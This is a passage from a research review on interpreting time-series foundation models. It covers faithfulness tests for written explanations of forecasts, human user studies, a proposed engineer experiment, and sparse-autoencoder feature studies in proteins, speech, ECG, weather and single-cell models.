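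On fev-bench, Chronos-2 clearly beat the statistical entries without being fitted to the series. The benchmark doesn't test the proposal, though, because those entries are automatic methods, and none has an agent that reads about the holidays and chooses terms for them. An agent would, however, take much longer than a foundation model to produce each forecast.

Other researchers question how general the zero-shot results are. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, link a model's zero-shot ability to the fields covered in its pre-training data. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a time series is only a container for data, so data from different fields share a format but not a meaning. Rob Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls the models "a real shift in how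 forecasts get produced", but recommends a paper whose title describes them as "Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped".

Simpler, readable models may already be competitive with foundation models. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* reports that principal component analysis followed by a linear model, fitted to each dataset, roughly matched the leading ones. Both steps are linear, so apart from any scaling, each forecast is a weighted sum of past readings, and an engineer could look up the weight on yesterday's peak.

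*TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes an agent that analyses a series, compares forecasters by cross-validation and explains the result in words. The forecasters it chooses from include foundation models, so the forecast may not come from an explicit model.

When an agent does fit a formula, its coefficients describe exactly what the formula computes. They can still mislead people about the grid, as the slope in the two-week load series did when the formula left out the jump. The agent's written reasons for choosing the formula need a separate check, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice.

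### Sentences about signals

Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, trained small language models to describe series. They generated 200 series from

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + κ(r̄ − rₜ₋₁) + uₜ, with r₀ = 0

where κ sets how quickly the series returns to its mean r̄, and uₜ is noise. A larger model, Mistral's Pixtral-large, received the numbers and a chart of each series and wrote three sentences, about the trend, the noise, and the location of the highest and lowest points. The researchers used 180 of the series to train two small Qwen2.5 models to write such sentences from the numbers alone.

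On the other 20 series, a separate language model compared each sentence with one computed directly from the data. It gave 1 for agreement, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither.

| Sentence about | 1.5 billion parameters, before → after | 0.5 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.475 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.80 |
| Highest and lowest points | 0.475 → 0.95 | 0.45 → 0.95 |

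The gains are large, but each score covers only 20 series, so one contradiction changes it by 0.05. On noise and extremes, both models began at about 0.5, the score a sentence with no relevant content would earn. The "before" scores come from separate questions because the untrained models couldn't produce the required format.

These models don't forecast, and a correct description can suggest the wrong forecast. With κ = 0.05, r̄ = 10 and no noise, the series reaches 4.0 after 10 steps and 6.4 after 20, so "an increasing trend" is accurate. Continuing at the average rate of the last 10 steps for another 40 gives 16.0. The correct forecast is 9.5, because the pull towards the mean, which the description omits, makes the series level off at 10.

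Newer time-series language models answer questions about real signals. *OpenTSLM* (Langer et al., 2025) connected a signal encoder to small language models and trained them to write a rationale followed by an answer. The best OpenTSLM model scored 69.9 out of 100, on a measure combining precision and recall, for identifying sleep stages from brain recordings. The best model trained on the same signals written out as text scored 9.1. The gap was smaller for recognising activities from motion sensors, at 67.6 to 60.4.

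Using Chronos-2 as the encoder, with its weights frozen, usually helped. It raised one model's sleep score from 51.4 to 68.3. The language model and connecting layers act like a large nonlinear probe, so the result doesn't show that Chronos-2 uses information about sleep stages in its forecasts.

Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of OpenTSLM's rationales for questions about ECGs and found the interpretation correct or partly correct in 92.9% of cases. The model answered only 46% of the full set of test questions correctly. The samples differ, and "partly correct" is a lenient standard, but the gap suggests that a rationale can look sound when the answer is wrong. The training data encourages this because GPT-4o wrote the example rationales after receiving a chart and the correct answer. OpenTSLM therefore learned from arguments for a known answer rather than from records of how anyone had reached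 it.

When a model misdescribes a signal early on, the error can also carry through its later reasoning. *Lapras* (2026) describes how this leads to a wrong answer with a plausible explanation that doesn't fit the signal. It proposes letting the model reason in vectors and write only the answer. A decoder can still turn those vectors into text, but someone then has to check that the text matches the vectors.

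Some models may hardly use the signal. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) describes an earlier multiple-choice benchmark on which models kept much of their score after researchers removed the time series. It also cites experiments on three forecasters built around language models, in which removing the language model often had little effect on accuracy.

### Testing whether the words explain the forecast

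An accurate explanation of a model's forecast should help a reader predict what the model will do. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations. They gave GPT-4 the history of a series and a written explanation of a model's forecast, and asked it to reproduce the forecast. As controls, they repeated the test with no explanation and with an explanation of a random forecast. The table shows GPT-4's errors in reproducing Moirai's forecasts on three collections of yearly series (lower is better).

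| Data | No explanation | Random forecast explained | Real forecast explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | 0.666 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| M3 | 0.730 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| M1 | 0.665 | 0.576 | 0.558 |

The real explanation helped most, but explaining a random forecast produced 83% to 92% of the same improvement. Most of the benefit probably came from the summary of the history, which both kinds of explanation contain. The real explanation had a clearer advantage with simpler forecasting methods. With exponential smoothing on the tourism data, explaining a random forecast produced only 45% of the improvement.

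Even that advantage doesn't show that the explanations give the forecaster's reasons, because the language model that wrote them received only the history and the forecast, not the forecaster's hidden states. Its text often describes the forecast, for example that the series will level off, which is enough to help GPT-4 redraw it. Aksu and colleagues therefore also tested each explanation on new series that GPT-4 generated to fit it. In this test, the real and random explanations for Moirai on the tourism data gave nearly the same error, 0.387 and 0.388. On M3 and M1, the error was 8% to 9% lower with the real explanation than with the random one.

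Another way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites. In September 2026, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLitmus*, asked ten large language models to predict how traffic would respond to a road incident, or a market to financial news, and to explain their answers. The researchers then changed one factor, such as the traffic before the incident, so that the right answer changed too. They scored the explanations by

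support = (pairs that cite the factor, with both answers right) / (pairs that cite the factor)

In the traffic tests, most models cited the changed factor in over 90% of pairs, but support was below 22%. People did better on matched questions, so the inputs contained the necessary information.

This result shows that a model citing a factor is a poor guide to whether it uses that factor correctly, but the score mixes wrong predictions with untrue explanations. A model that was right 47% of the time on each version independently would have a support of about 22%. Gong and colleagues would also count an explanation as unsupported if the model responded to the factor in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Recording whether the answer moved in the right direction would better separate wrong predictions from untrue explanations.

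Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, try to make the written reasoning a cause of the forecast. In their system, from November 2026, a language model receives the series and a report of an event such as a heatwave. It writes out its reasoning and ends with an instruction that states when the event will act, in which direction, and roughly how strongly. A small network compresses the language model's hidden states into a few vectors Z, which every block of Chronos-2 uses to update its own hidden states h:

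h ← h + tanh(g) · CrossAttn(h, Z)

CrossAttn is an attention step that draws information from Z, and g is a learned number that sets its strength. If g is zero, the language model has no effect on that block. Chronos-2 then makes the forecast. The combination, which also produces written reasoning, forecast more accurately than either model alone in most fields.

The sentences may not have caused that gain. The vectors Z also draw on the language model's hidden states for the series and the event report, so information can reach Chronos-2 without appearing in the written reasoning. Human reviewers checked a sample of the forecasting rationales in the training data against the series and the report, and passed 97.7% of them. They didn't check whether the rationales matched what drives the forecast. The language model that wrote those rationales could also see the future values. A direct test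 is to change only the instruction, from a rise to a fall, and see whether the forecast falls. If Zhang and colleagues computed Z from the instruction alone, the event report could affect the forecast only through words that a person can read.

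## Studies with human readers

Most of the XForecast tests used GPT-4 in place of human readers, but Aksu and colleagues also showed some of their explanations to people. A few other researchers have shown people explanations of heartbeat, heart rate and stock price data. The results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the grid engineer reads an explanation of why tomorrow's forecast peak is 3 gigawatts above today's. Researchers could ask the engineer whether they like this explanation better than another (*preference*), or how sure they feel and how much they trust the model (*confidence*). They could also test whether the engineer can predict the model's forecast for a new series (*simulatability*), or whether the engineer buys the right amount of reserve capacity (*decision quality*).

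Predicting a model's output is different from predicting the correct answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts a participant's prediction as successful when it matches the classifier's output, even if both are wrong. Someone who recognises the bird can therefore fail the test when the classifier misidentifies it. Similarly, an engineer with 20 years' experience might forecast the evening peak well without understanding the model, so a good test needs some series that the model gets wrong.

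### Preference and trust

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, recruited 455 people online who most likely had no training in machine learning. Participants saw a network's decision with two explanations and chose the one they thought was better. Some explanations highlighted parts of the input, and another kind showed the training examples whose responses in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to the input's. The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was offered.

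| Method | ECG heartbeats | Spoken words | Images | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 84.8% | 70.9% | 89.6% | 43.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ (heat map) | 42.0% | 48.1% | 50.8% | – |
| Gradient saliency map | 40.4% | 46.1% | 39.4% | – |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 32.8% | 34.7% | 33.7% | 59.9% |
| LIME (simple local model) | – | – | 47.7% | 70.4% |

Examples scored much higher than the other methods for heartbeats, which partly explains why highlighting scored low. Each method was compared with every other method equally often, so the four heartbeat scores must average 50%, and a high score for one brings the average of the other three below 50%.

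People can also dislike a faithful explanation. The heat maps sometimes highlighted flat stretches of the ECG instead of the spikes, and Jeyakumar and colleagues think such mismatches with intuition made highlighting less popular. But the network may have used the flat stretches. The participants were also poorly placed to judge whether an explanation was faithful. The researchers expected them to know so little about ECGs that the attention checks included the correct label. A few similar-looking beats labeled "normal" would seem a good reason for the answer "normal", whatever the network had relied on.

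Heat maps didn't help doctors much in one study, even though doctors can read ECGs. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined maps from a network that infers a patient's sex from a ten-second recording. They could not name any waveform that the network consistently responded to, and they struggled to understand how the maps were produced. Earlier research had pointed to the downslope of the R wave, but the maps did not consistently highlight it. The task was hard because doctors don't know how to tell sex from an ECG, so they had no familiar sign to look for. Maps for an arrhythmia might have been easier to read.

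Cardiologists were more positive about written reports. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read reports combining Shapley values with a language model's text. Eleven agreed that the reports increase trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With only 12 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 12 runs from 62% to almost 100%. The survey also collected only opinions. Similarly, the clinicians who rated Yeo and colleagues' dictionary entries and OpenTSLM's rationales gave opinions on explanations without having to use them in a task.

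Trust can be high whatever the explanation contains. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. The clinicians saw three sets of example forecasts. The INSIGHTS method chose one set by looking for steep trends, values outside the normal range and sudden changes, while avoiding examples with similar shapes. An older method, ProtoDash, chose the second, and the third was chosen at random.

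The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy after every set, including the random one, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that they learned different things from different sets. They rarely made observations about the model after seeing the random set, and they commented on how it handles oscillations only after seeing the INSIGHTS set. One clinician noticed that the model favoured the last three readings, which matched a setting in its design.

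Text can raise such ratings even when the reader already has a chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people who had seen few such charts before gained the most. The study covered tables, text and images but not signals, and it did not test whether participants understood the model.

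### Predicting the model's output

A study of image classification shows how little an explanation may help people predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. All participants could study 12 similar images with the classifier's results, and half also saw saliency maps for those examples.

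Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time (8.5 of 14 images), compared with 55.1% (7.7 images) for those without (p = 0.045). Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, because the classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images. The maps changed what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features participants mentioned when they had maps and 55% when they didn't. Participants were equally confident with and without maps.

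Participants were worse at predicting the classifier's output when it was wrong. Across all groups, they predicted its output correctly for 79.4% of the images it classified correctly, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people overestimated the classifier's performance on difficult images. An engineer who overestimated a forecasting model in the same way would trust its forecasts on the days when they most needed checking.

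People did better in a study of stock prices, but the forecaster was much simpler. Eini Porat and colleagues built a model that predicts each price from the previous price plus noise. They showed 103 students six example forecasts, chosen by INSIGHTS for 49 students and by ProtoDash for the other 54. The students then looked at four new charts and picked the model's forecast from three candidates. Guessing would give 33% correct. Students were right 77% of the time with INSIGHTS and 68% with ProtoDash (p = 0.08), a difference of about a third of a question per person.

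Both groups clearly learned something from the examples, but this forecaster's curve is roughly the real one shifted by a step, which is easy to recognise in a new chart. Chronos-2 might continue a weekly cycle in one series and flatten out in the next, so students would probably learn much less from six examples. The study had no group with randomly chosen examples, so it can't show how much careful selection helps. Students rated the INSIGHTS examples as more complete (p = 0.03) and the task as less demanding (p = 0.04), so the evidence for an advantage is stronger in their ratings than in their answers.

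Aksu and colleagues gave participants a harder task, drawing forecasts for 20 series, first without an explanation and then with one. The drawings improved by 5% with explanations rated useful in the automatic tests and got 11% worse with those rated not useful. If the 20 examples were split evenly between the two groups, the explanations made the drawings slightly worse on average. Everyone drew first without the explanation, so some of the change may come from seeing the series a second time. No one received an explanation of a random forecast as a control, though such explanations had produced most of GPT-4's improvement with Moirai.

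Aksu and colleagues then showed people the actual forecast and asked whether the explanation was useful. They measured agreement with the automatic tests by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for people's opinions and 0.42 for whether their drawings had improved. If chance agreement was 50%, these values correspond to agreement in 79% and 71% of cases. The automatic tests may therefore be better at identifying explanations that people consider useful than ones that help them, though 20 examples are too few to be sure.

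### Decisions

None of these signal studies measured decisions, and research on other data gives mixed results. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance, and experiments in which saliency maps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people were less accurate with feature scores than with the raw data alone, and another in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations.

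Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations of energy forecasts, but with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 evaluated forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The first of five tasks was to place the forecast's error in one of four ranges.

| Information in addition to the forecast and its inputs | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
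| Shapley values and the model's usual error | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the judges became more confident. Most of that rise came when they saw the numbers, before they saw any text. The judges were also poor at this task. Always choosing an error between 5% and 15% would have been right 48% of the time, because 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in that range. Their lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would not help an engineer.

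In another task, the judges had to detect forecasts made from abnormal inputs, and written explanations appeared to make them worse at it. If people react the same way, a fluent explanation could stop an engineer from noticing a faulty meter.

### Plots of MOMENT's hidden states

Some researchers hope that analysts can read a model's hidden states from a plot. In *Decoding Latent Spaces*, Santamaria-Valenzuela, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) connected MOMENT to DeepVATS, a tool that draws each window of a series as a point and places windows with similar hidden states close together. They used five datasets, four of them artificial. A readable plot would separate the segments of a series, set its anomalies apart or arrange the points along its trend.

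The plots mostly didn't do this. For an artificial series with four segments, the plot from the smallest MOMENT model cleanly separated only one. For a series with a trend, the plotted points wound back and forth like a spring, so a point's position did not show how far the trend had progressed.

A lower error in filling in masked values is a poor guide to how readable a plot will be. Further training reduced MOMENT's error by up to 22% for the small model, 10% for the medium one and 4% for the large one, with little visible effect on most plots. One of the large model's plots got worse, because further training moved two anomalies from the corner of a cluster, where an analyst might spot them, to the middle. DeepVATS's usual network, which is far smaller, had an error more than three times MOMENT's but produced plots in which the same anomalies were easier to find.

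The study had no participants. The researchers inspected the plots themselves, knowing what each series contained. The numerical results measure how well MOMENT fills in missing values. An analyst who didn't know where the anomalies were might find the plots even harder to read. Some of the difficulty may also come from the plotting method, which reduces at least 512 numbers per window to two coordinates.

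### An experiment with a foundation model

Only one of these studies, by Aksu and colleagues, gave people explanations that could include a time-series foundation model's forecasts. Moirai was one of their five forecasters, and the reported averages don't separate it from the others. None of the studies tested whether saliency maps, sparse autoencoder features or lists of signal properties help people understand such a model. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) lists user studies of decisions and trust as future work for counterfactuals, which show how a series would have to change to get a different result.

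A suitable experiment could ask engineers to predict how Chronos-2 reacts to a change. In a training phase, each engineer would study several load series with their forecasts. In the test, they would see a new series and its forecast, then a copy of the series with one property changed, such as a smaller jump or a later daily peak. They would estimate how far the forecast of the next evening's peak moves. With p for the engineer's estimate and Δŷ for the actual forecast response, the score over all questions would be

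1 − Σ|p − Δŷ| / Σ|Δŷ|

which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for someone who always answers "no change". If the forecast falls by 1.2 gigawatts and the engineer says 0.9, the score for that question is 0.75.

The engineers would be divided at random into five groups, which see different material in training:

- the series and forecasts alone
- a written explanation that belongs to a different series
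- highlighted hours
- similar series with their forecasts
- named signal properties, with the forecast response to each.

The second group is needed because any text might raise people's confidence or encourage them to look longer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image classifiers with 1,150 participants, used a similar control with uninformative explanations. It also withheld all explanations during the test so that they could not reveal the answer. This is even more important for forecasts, because a written explanation often describes the forecast itself. The test should combine properties or use changes of different sizes from those in training, because repeating the training changes would give the fifth group an unfair advantage.

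The test should include some series on which Chronos-2 behaves oddly. For example, it tends to forecast a decline after growth that levels off near 200. An engineer relying on common sense would expect the level to hold, and only someone who had learned how the model behaves would predict the decline.

The same engineers could then decide how much generating capacity to have ready. If each megawatt costs 1 unit and each megawatt of shortage costs 10, the cost of having r megawatts ready when demand turns out to be y is

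r + 10 · max(0, y − r)

The expected cost is lowest when the chance of a shortage is 10%, so an engineer who fully trusts Chronos-2 should choose its 0.9 quantile. If some of the series contained planted meter faults, that choice would be wrong on those days, and the money people saved compared with always choosing the quantile would show whether an explanation helps them notice the faults. Having the same people rate their preference and confidence would show whether the explanations they like are the ones that save money.

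To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 16(σ/δ)² engineers per group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 11 percentage points and a difference of 5.6 points. With those values, a study would need about 62 engineers per group, or 310 for five groups. To detect a difference of 10 points with the same standard deviation, it would need about 20 per group.

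## Comparison with models of proteins, cells, sound and weather

The named signal properties in that experiment would come from a short list drawn up by researchers. Biologists have a much longer list for proteins. Swiss-Prot, a public database, records which parts of a protein bind a particular molecule, which family the protein belongs to and much else, so a researcher can look up the stretches that activate a protein model's feature. No comparable catalogue exists for the patches that activate a feature of Chronos-2, and this may be the main reason time-series models are hard to interpret. If so, features should be easier to name in fields with a good catalogue, even when the model takes in raw signals.

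### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein models usually treat each amino acid as a unit, much as language models treat words. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. Its developers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the model's internal values. Using 100,000 proteins, they compared the features with 562 concepts for single amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. Of the active features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. Most of the labeled features detect one protein family or domain.

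The untrained dictionary is a necessary control because some features will match entries in a large catalogue by chance. A feature with a 0.1% chance of matching any one entry by luck has a 63% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 independent entries.

The share of labeled features is no higher than for the first Chronos, where Mishra labeled 17.2% with only ten names. But the share can't be used to compare fields, because it depends on how specific the names are. Mishra's were broad, such as "seasonality", and a catalogue with the single entry "protein" would label every feature. *RumiFold*'s developers also didn't remove or add any feature, so their labels don't show what the model uses.

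### Speech features that people can hear

Sound is a raw signal too, but people can listen to the recordings that activate a feature. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained dictionaries of 6,144 features on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. They inspected the clips that activated features most strongly and compared the features with existing labels. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with a combined precision and recall score of 0.6, and others responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

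For 92% of time frames in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT, at least one active feature had the right phoneme as its label. This scoring is lenient, since about 50 features are active per frame and wrong labels don't count against the result. If all 50 had random labels from a set of 40 phonemes, at least one would be right 72% of the time.

One example directly supports the catalogue explanation. The researchers also used software to caption the clips, and it described a feature that responds specifically to the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". The description was vague because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so its vocabulary lacked terms for phonetic detail.

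A concept with a familiar name can still be spread across many features, though. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, to make the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognisable. Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had removed more than 27%.

They also steered Whisper, which sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. They picked the 100 features that best predicted this error and shifted them in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of recordings, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as large raised the word error rate to 98.4%. A regression chose the 100 features, so this causal test worked without anyone naming what they represented.

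### Heartbeats: raw patches with a catalogue

ECG models are the closest comparison because they are also time-series models. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) studies a model that splits each of the 12 leads into patches of 25 voltages, each covering a tenth of a second. On its own, a patch has no more meaning than one of TimesFM-3's 32-value patches. But cardiologists have names for hundreds of rhythms, shapes and diagnoses.

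The researchers trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on 150,000 ECGs. For each of 16 diagnoses, they found the feature that best separated recordings with that diagnosis from those without it. They scored the separation with the same measure that Aionoscope uses for detecting components, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Target | Best feature | Best single number in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
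| Diagnoses | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Waveform measurements, such as a wide QRS complex | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, because it offers 8,192 candidates and the hidden states offer only 768. Probes that combined all the dictionary's features also did slightly better than probes on the hidden states (0.946 compared with 0.929 for diagnoses). But the feature probes used each feature's highest value in the recording, while the hidden-state probes used averages, which can hide a brief abnormal beat.

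Removing features tied to a diagnosis selectively changed a downstream model's outputs, so these features can affect its predictions. The result shows that single features of a raw signal can match terms experts already use.

### A hurricane feature that changes the forecast

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts the global weather six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. It holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on one of its middle layers and compared the features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best feature scored 0.48 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the best single number in the hidden states scored 0.01.

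They then multiplied this feature's activity by 1 + γ during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. To keep the autoencoder's errors out of the result, they added back the part of the hidden state that it had failed to reconstruct:

h′ = ĥ(γ) + (h − ĥ)

With γ = 0, the model runs as usual. Positive values of γ made the hurricane stronger and negative values made it weaker, while its path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase, 50%, produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere.

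Physics provides a further check. Around the eye of a hurricane, wind and pressure should roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. For moderate values of γ, GraphCast's wind and pressure stayed in balance. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers may have repaired an unnatural edit, so the balance doesn't prove that the feature itself encodes a physically complete hurricane.

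Two features unexpectedly matched real-world records of the seasonal extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. A seasonal rhythm alone would have been weak evidence, because a dictionary trained on a version of GraphCast with random weights also contained features with daily and yearly rhythms.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, found that a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure structure each relate to several features. In the deeper layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even better. They point out that other phenomena, such as weather fronts, need a measurable definition before the method can be applied to them.

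### Gene regulation: matches that may not matter

Cell biology has large catalogues too, but a match with one may be weak evidence of how a model makes predictions. Geneformer, a foundation model for single cells, receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. Some genes, called transcription factors, control others, and the database TRRUST lists known pairs of transcription factors and the genes they control. Researchers have used the attention between two genes as evidence that one controls the other.

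*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) tested this practice with 37 analyses. The five best of Geneformer's 324 attention heads scored 0.70 to 0.75 at ranking TRRUST pairs above other pairs, compared with 0.58 for the average head. Geneformer's attention also scored 0.704 at predicting which other genes would change in experiments where biologists had silenced 280 genes one at a time. The table shows how far this second score fell after removing either the heads that best matched TRRUST, labeled "regulatory", or random heads.

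| Heads removed | Drop with "regulatory" heads | Drop with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but highly significant drop. Removing regulatory heads never lowered it significantly. Making the attention of the top five or ten regulatory heads uniform also left the score almost unchanged, as did removing the feed-forward networks from layers 13 to 15. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are less causally important than random ones.

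The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Removing 50 random heads had almost no effect, so the drop after removing 20 may depend on which heads were randomly picked.

A bigger problem is that the score seems to use only layer 13's attention, which edits to later layers can't alter. The score's starting value equals the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14 changed it by exactly zero. TRRUST matches are strongest in late layers and peak at layer 15, so many regulatory heads probably come too late to affect the score, however much the model uses them. By contrast, an average of 13 or 14 out of 20 random heads would come before layer 13, early enough to affect it.

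Geneformer's own outputs, however, suggest that the regulatory heads matter more to the model's predictions than random heads do. When Kendiukhov disturbed equal numbers of each, disturbing the regulatory heads changed the outputs 23 times as much. He presents this as proof that the interventions had a real effect.

The study also gives a stronger reason for caution, which is that attention can match a catalogue of gene regulation without improving predictions of what happens when a gene is silenced. The variance of a gene's activity, calculated without Geneformer, predicted whether the gene would respond when another was silenced with a score of 0.881. Adding average activity and the share of cells with no reading raised the score to 0.895, and adding attention to these three measures changed it by −0.0004. In cells from the retina, attention scored 0.748 and a simple correlation between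 genes scored 0.658, but attention again added almost nothing to the three simple measures.

A month later, the same author examined features instead of heads in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Of Geneformer's 82,525 active features, 52.4% matched at least one of five gene databases. Removing a feature typically changed the outputs for genes in its matching category 2.36 times as much as for other genes. Some of this selectivity is built into the method, because a feature gets its label from the genes that activate it most, and removing it has a direct effect only on the hidden states where it was active.

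The features that responded to silencing a transcription factor matched that factor's known targets in only 3 of 48 cases. On average, fewer than three features responded to each silenced gene, so the test had few chances to find a match. Still, it gives no reason to treat a database label as evidence that the model has learned which genes control which others.

### How far a catalogue explains the difference

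| Field | Unit of input | Existing catalogue | Way to check a feature | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Amino acid | Swiss-Prot | Overlap with annotations | None in *RumiFold* |
| Cells | Gene | TRRUST and other gene databases | Overlap with known groups of genes | Removing heads or features |
| Speech | Short frame of sound | Phonemes and sound labels | Listening, comparison with labels | Removing vowel features, steering |
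| Heart | Patch of 25 voltages | Diagnoses and ECG measurements | Separating recordings with and without a diagnosis | Removing features tied to a diagnosis |
| Weather | Weather at a point on the globe | Storm and sea-ice records | Overlap on a map | Strengthening or weakening one feature |
| General time series | Reading or patch | Short lists made for each study | Correlation with artificial series | Removing features, often without a clean baseline |

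The table supports the explanation as it applies to naming features. The heart model is the best evidence because its features match clinical terms even though its input is as raw as a forecasting model's. But unlike Chronos-2, it handles only one kind of signal, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a catalogue from the benefit of a narrow field.

The number of concepts that features match depends on the model as well as on the catalogue of concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two sizes of the protein model ESM2 using the same 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Features from the 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 concepts, while features from the 8-million-parameter model matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder.

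Catalogued features also may not reappear when a dictionary is trained again. When Liu and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same layer of GraphCast, the best cyclone feature in each scored from 0.345 to 0.512. For HuBERT, a second dictionary with different starting weights recovered 70% of the features in layer 10 but only 7% in layer 1. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) therefore scores reproducibility separately from how well single features match clinical concepts.

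The size of the catalogue seems to matter little for causal evidence. Proteins have one of the largest catalogues, but *RumiFold* includes no causal test. The clearest causal result comes from weather, where the researchers needed labels for only one phenomenon. It helped that they could check the altered forecast against physics, just as Aparin and colleagues could check Whisper's transcripts against the spoken words. Artificial series allow a similar check on forecasts, so time-series models are at no disadvantage in this respect.

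Researchers can also write a catalogue where none exists. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests three models of brain recordings on five clinical tasks against a list of 63 quantities. The quantities include spectral power, signal complexity and relations between channels, all computed directly from the signal. Many of them would also make sense for electricity demand, but an engineer would need to add entries for holidays, cold spells and faulty meters.
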